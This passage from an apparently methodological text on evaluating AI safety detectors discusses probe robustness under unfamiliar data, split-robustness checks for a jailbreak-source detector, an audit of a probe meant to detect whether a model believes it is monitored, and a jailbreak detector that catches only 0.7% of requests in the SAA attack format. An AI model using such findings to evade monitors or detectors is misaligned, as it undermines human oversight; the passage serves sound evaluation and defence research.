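Besides lowering the average, unfamiliar data can increase the spread between detectors that look equally good on familiar data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured this with ProbeDrift, a set of tests for probes that estimate how reliable a language model's answers are. These probes look for wrong answers, not harmful prompts. Their metric is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It orders answers by the probe's uncertainty, discards the most uncertain ones step by step, and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain:

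PRR = (AUC of probe − AUC of random order) / (AUC of perfect order − AUC of random order)

where each AUC is the area under the resulting quality curve. A perfect probe has a PRR of 1, random guessing gives 0, and a probe that discards the better answers first has a negative PRR.

Stacey and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, each with five random seeds, and tested them on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of PRR across the seeds.

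| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Other datasets, including question answering | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| Datasets for a different task | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

Two SDs, each from five runs, must differ by a factor of 3.1 for the difference to be significant. The middle-layer probe's increase from 0.03 to 0.10 is close to that threshold and, because the figures are rounded, could fall on either side of it. The last-layer probe's increase from 0.03 to 0.18 is well above it. When Stacey and colleagues averaged the middle-layer results over three test datasets, the spread was smaller but still grew, from 0.01 to 0.05.

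One likely reason is that the training data don't fully determine the probe. Two probes can weight a feature quite differently and still agree on SciQ if that feature hardly varies there, but they disagree on data where it varies a lot. When the last-layer probe was trained on a different task, its original run had a PRR of −0.33, while the five-seed average was −0.02. Someone who saw only the original run would conclude the probe was much worse than guessing.

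The 0.10 comes from varying seeds, not calibration splits, and PRR is not on the same scale as AUROC, so it can't be used to estimate the size of RTV's split SD on new data. But the same mechanism could apply to calibration splits. A researcher who has already fitted K detectors can check this by scoring all of them on a second test set from an unfamiliar source, which gives a second mean and a second split SD without any refitting.

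### A second split of the same pool

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* carefully distinguishes repeating an experiment on new random splits from replicating it. Its detector monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when none of the known attack methods explains the recent prompts. In each test, the researchers leave one of eleven attack methods out of the calibration data and check whether the detector raises an alarm when the stream switches to that method.

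On the second set of splits, the detector caught 41.4% of these switches, with a 95% interval of 28.2% to 58.9%. The interval is 31 points wide because the bootstrap resamples the attack methods, and there are only eleven. Resampling single prompts or streams would probably have given a much narrower interval, but that interval would have applied only to those eleven methods.

The paper also reports that new attack methods are harder to detect when they resemble a known one. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between the detection rate and the estimated separation from the nearest known method was 0.98. The second set of splits gave 0.981. Both figures come from the same eleven methods and the same stored activations, so their agreement shows that the correlation isn't due to a lucky partition, but another eleven methods could still give a weaker one. The paper calls the second set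 a "split-robustness check", "not a second population of jailbreaks".

### Shortcuts and wrong labels

If a misleading clue is present throughout the pool, the AUROC can be perfect on every split. One audit examined a probe meant to detect whether a language model believes it is being monitored. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored contexts with an AUROC of 1.00. When the auditor removed a single tag from the prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length hardly changed the AUROC.

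Random splits of prompts that all follow this pattern would have given an AUROC of 1.00 with an SD of zero. Editing the test prompts showed that the detector depended on the tag, and removing the random stretch showed that the detector wasn't just reacting to missing text.

The edit alone doesn't prove that the probe was only detecting the tag. The model could also use the tag to tell whether it was being monitored, so removing the tag may also have removed the model's belief about monitoring. As further evidence, the auditor found that removing the probe's direction from the activations did not remove the behaviour that direction was supposed to explain. A more direct test would give the model the same information in different words and check whether the probe still works.

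Similar edits can help explain why a detector misses an attack. MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.7% of the 850 harmful requests that Tehabsim and colleagues put in the SAA format. It caught 96.9% of the same requests without the ending that this format adds. The AUROC rose much less, from 0.851 to 0.986.

Random splits can reveal a flaw if some draws contain more of it than others, as with the three badly formatted prompts in MTK's pool. Tehabsim and colleagues confirmed the effect of those prompts by replacing them with ordinary harmful ones, which lowered the AUROC for SAA. Replacing ordinary prompts had a much smaller effect.

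Wrong labels are harder to notice because they affect the measurement as well as the detector. If the same automated grader labels the calibration and test examples, a detector that reproduces the grader's mistakes is scored as correct on them in every split. Tehabsim and colleagues hand-checked 40 answers that HarmBench's grader had marked as harmful, and only three (7.5%, exact 95% interval 1.6% to 20.4%) met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts flagged, not the share of harmful answers prevented. Testing for this problem requires people to relabel a random sample without seeing the detector's scores or the original labels.

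### The dispute over random splits

Researchers in language processing have disagreed about how useful random splits are. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, objected to comparing systems on one fixed split of a dataset into training and test data. They reproduced published results on the standard split, but some of the rankings did not reliably hold when they split the data at random. They concluded that researchers should use random splits.

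*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard and Ebert, 2021) argues that random splits are also too optimistic. Its 2020 preprint compares them with newly collected data from the same domain. On one task, the language model BERT made 80% fewer errors than a random baseline when the data were split at random, but only 45% fewer on average over five new samples. Splits designed to make the training and test data as different as possible still gave better results than the new samples in four of seven cases.

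The system that does better on random splits can also do worse on new data. In the preprint, removing one component from a program that labels parts of speech lowered its accuracy on random splits to 0.952, but the program did significantly better without that component on the new sample. A comparison of two safety detectors on random splits of one pool could likewise favour the one that does worse on new data, however small the p-value.

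New samples are a better guide than random splits to performance on new data, as Søgaard and Ebert argue. Random splits can still show whether a published ranking depends on one particular division of the data, which is the question Gorman and Bedrick asked. The rankings they could not reproduce were unreliable even when the new splits came from the same source.

Random splits need no new prompts or labels, so it makes sense to run them first. For example, the bank-only redraws of MTK on Mistral are enough to show that its detection rate for SAA depends on the bank. A larger or better-chosen bank might make the detector steadier, and only then would it be worth collecting new attacks to test it on.
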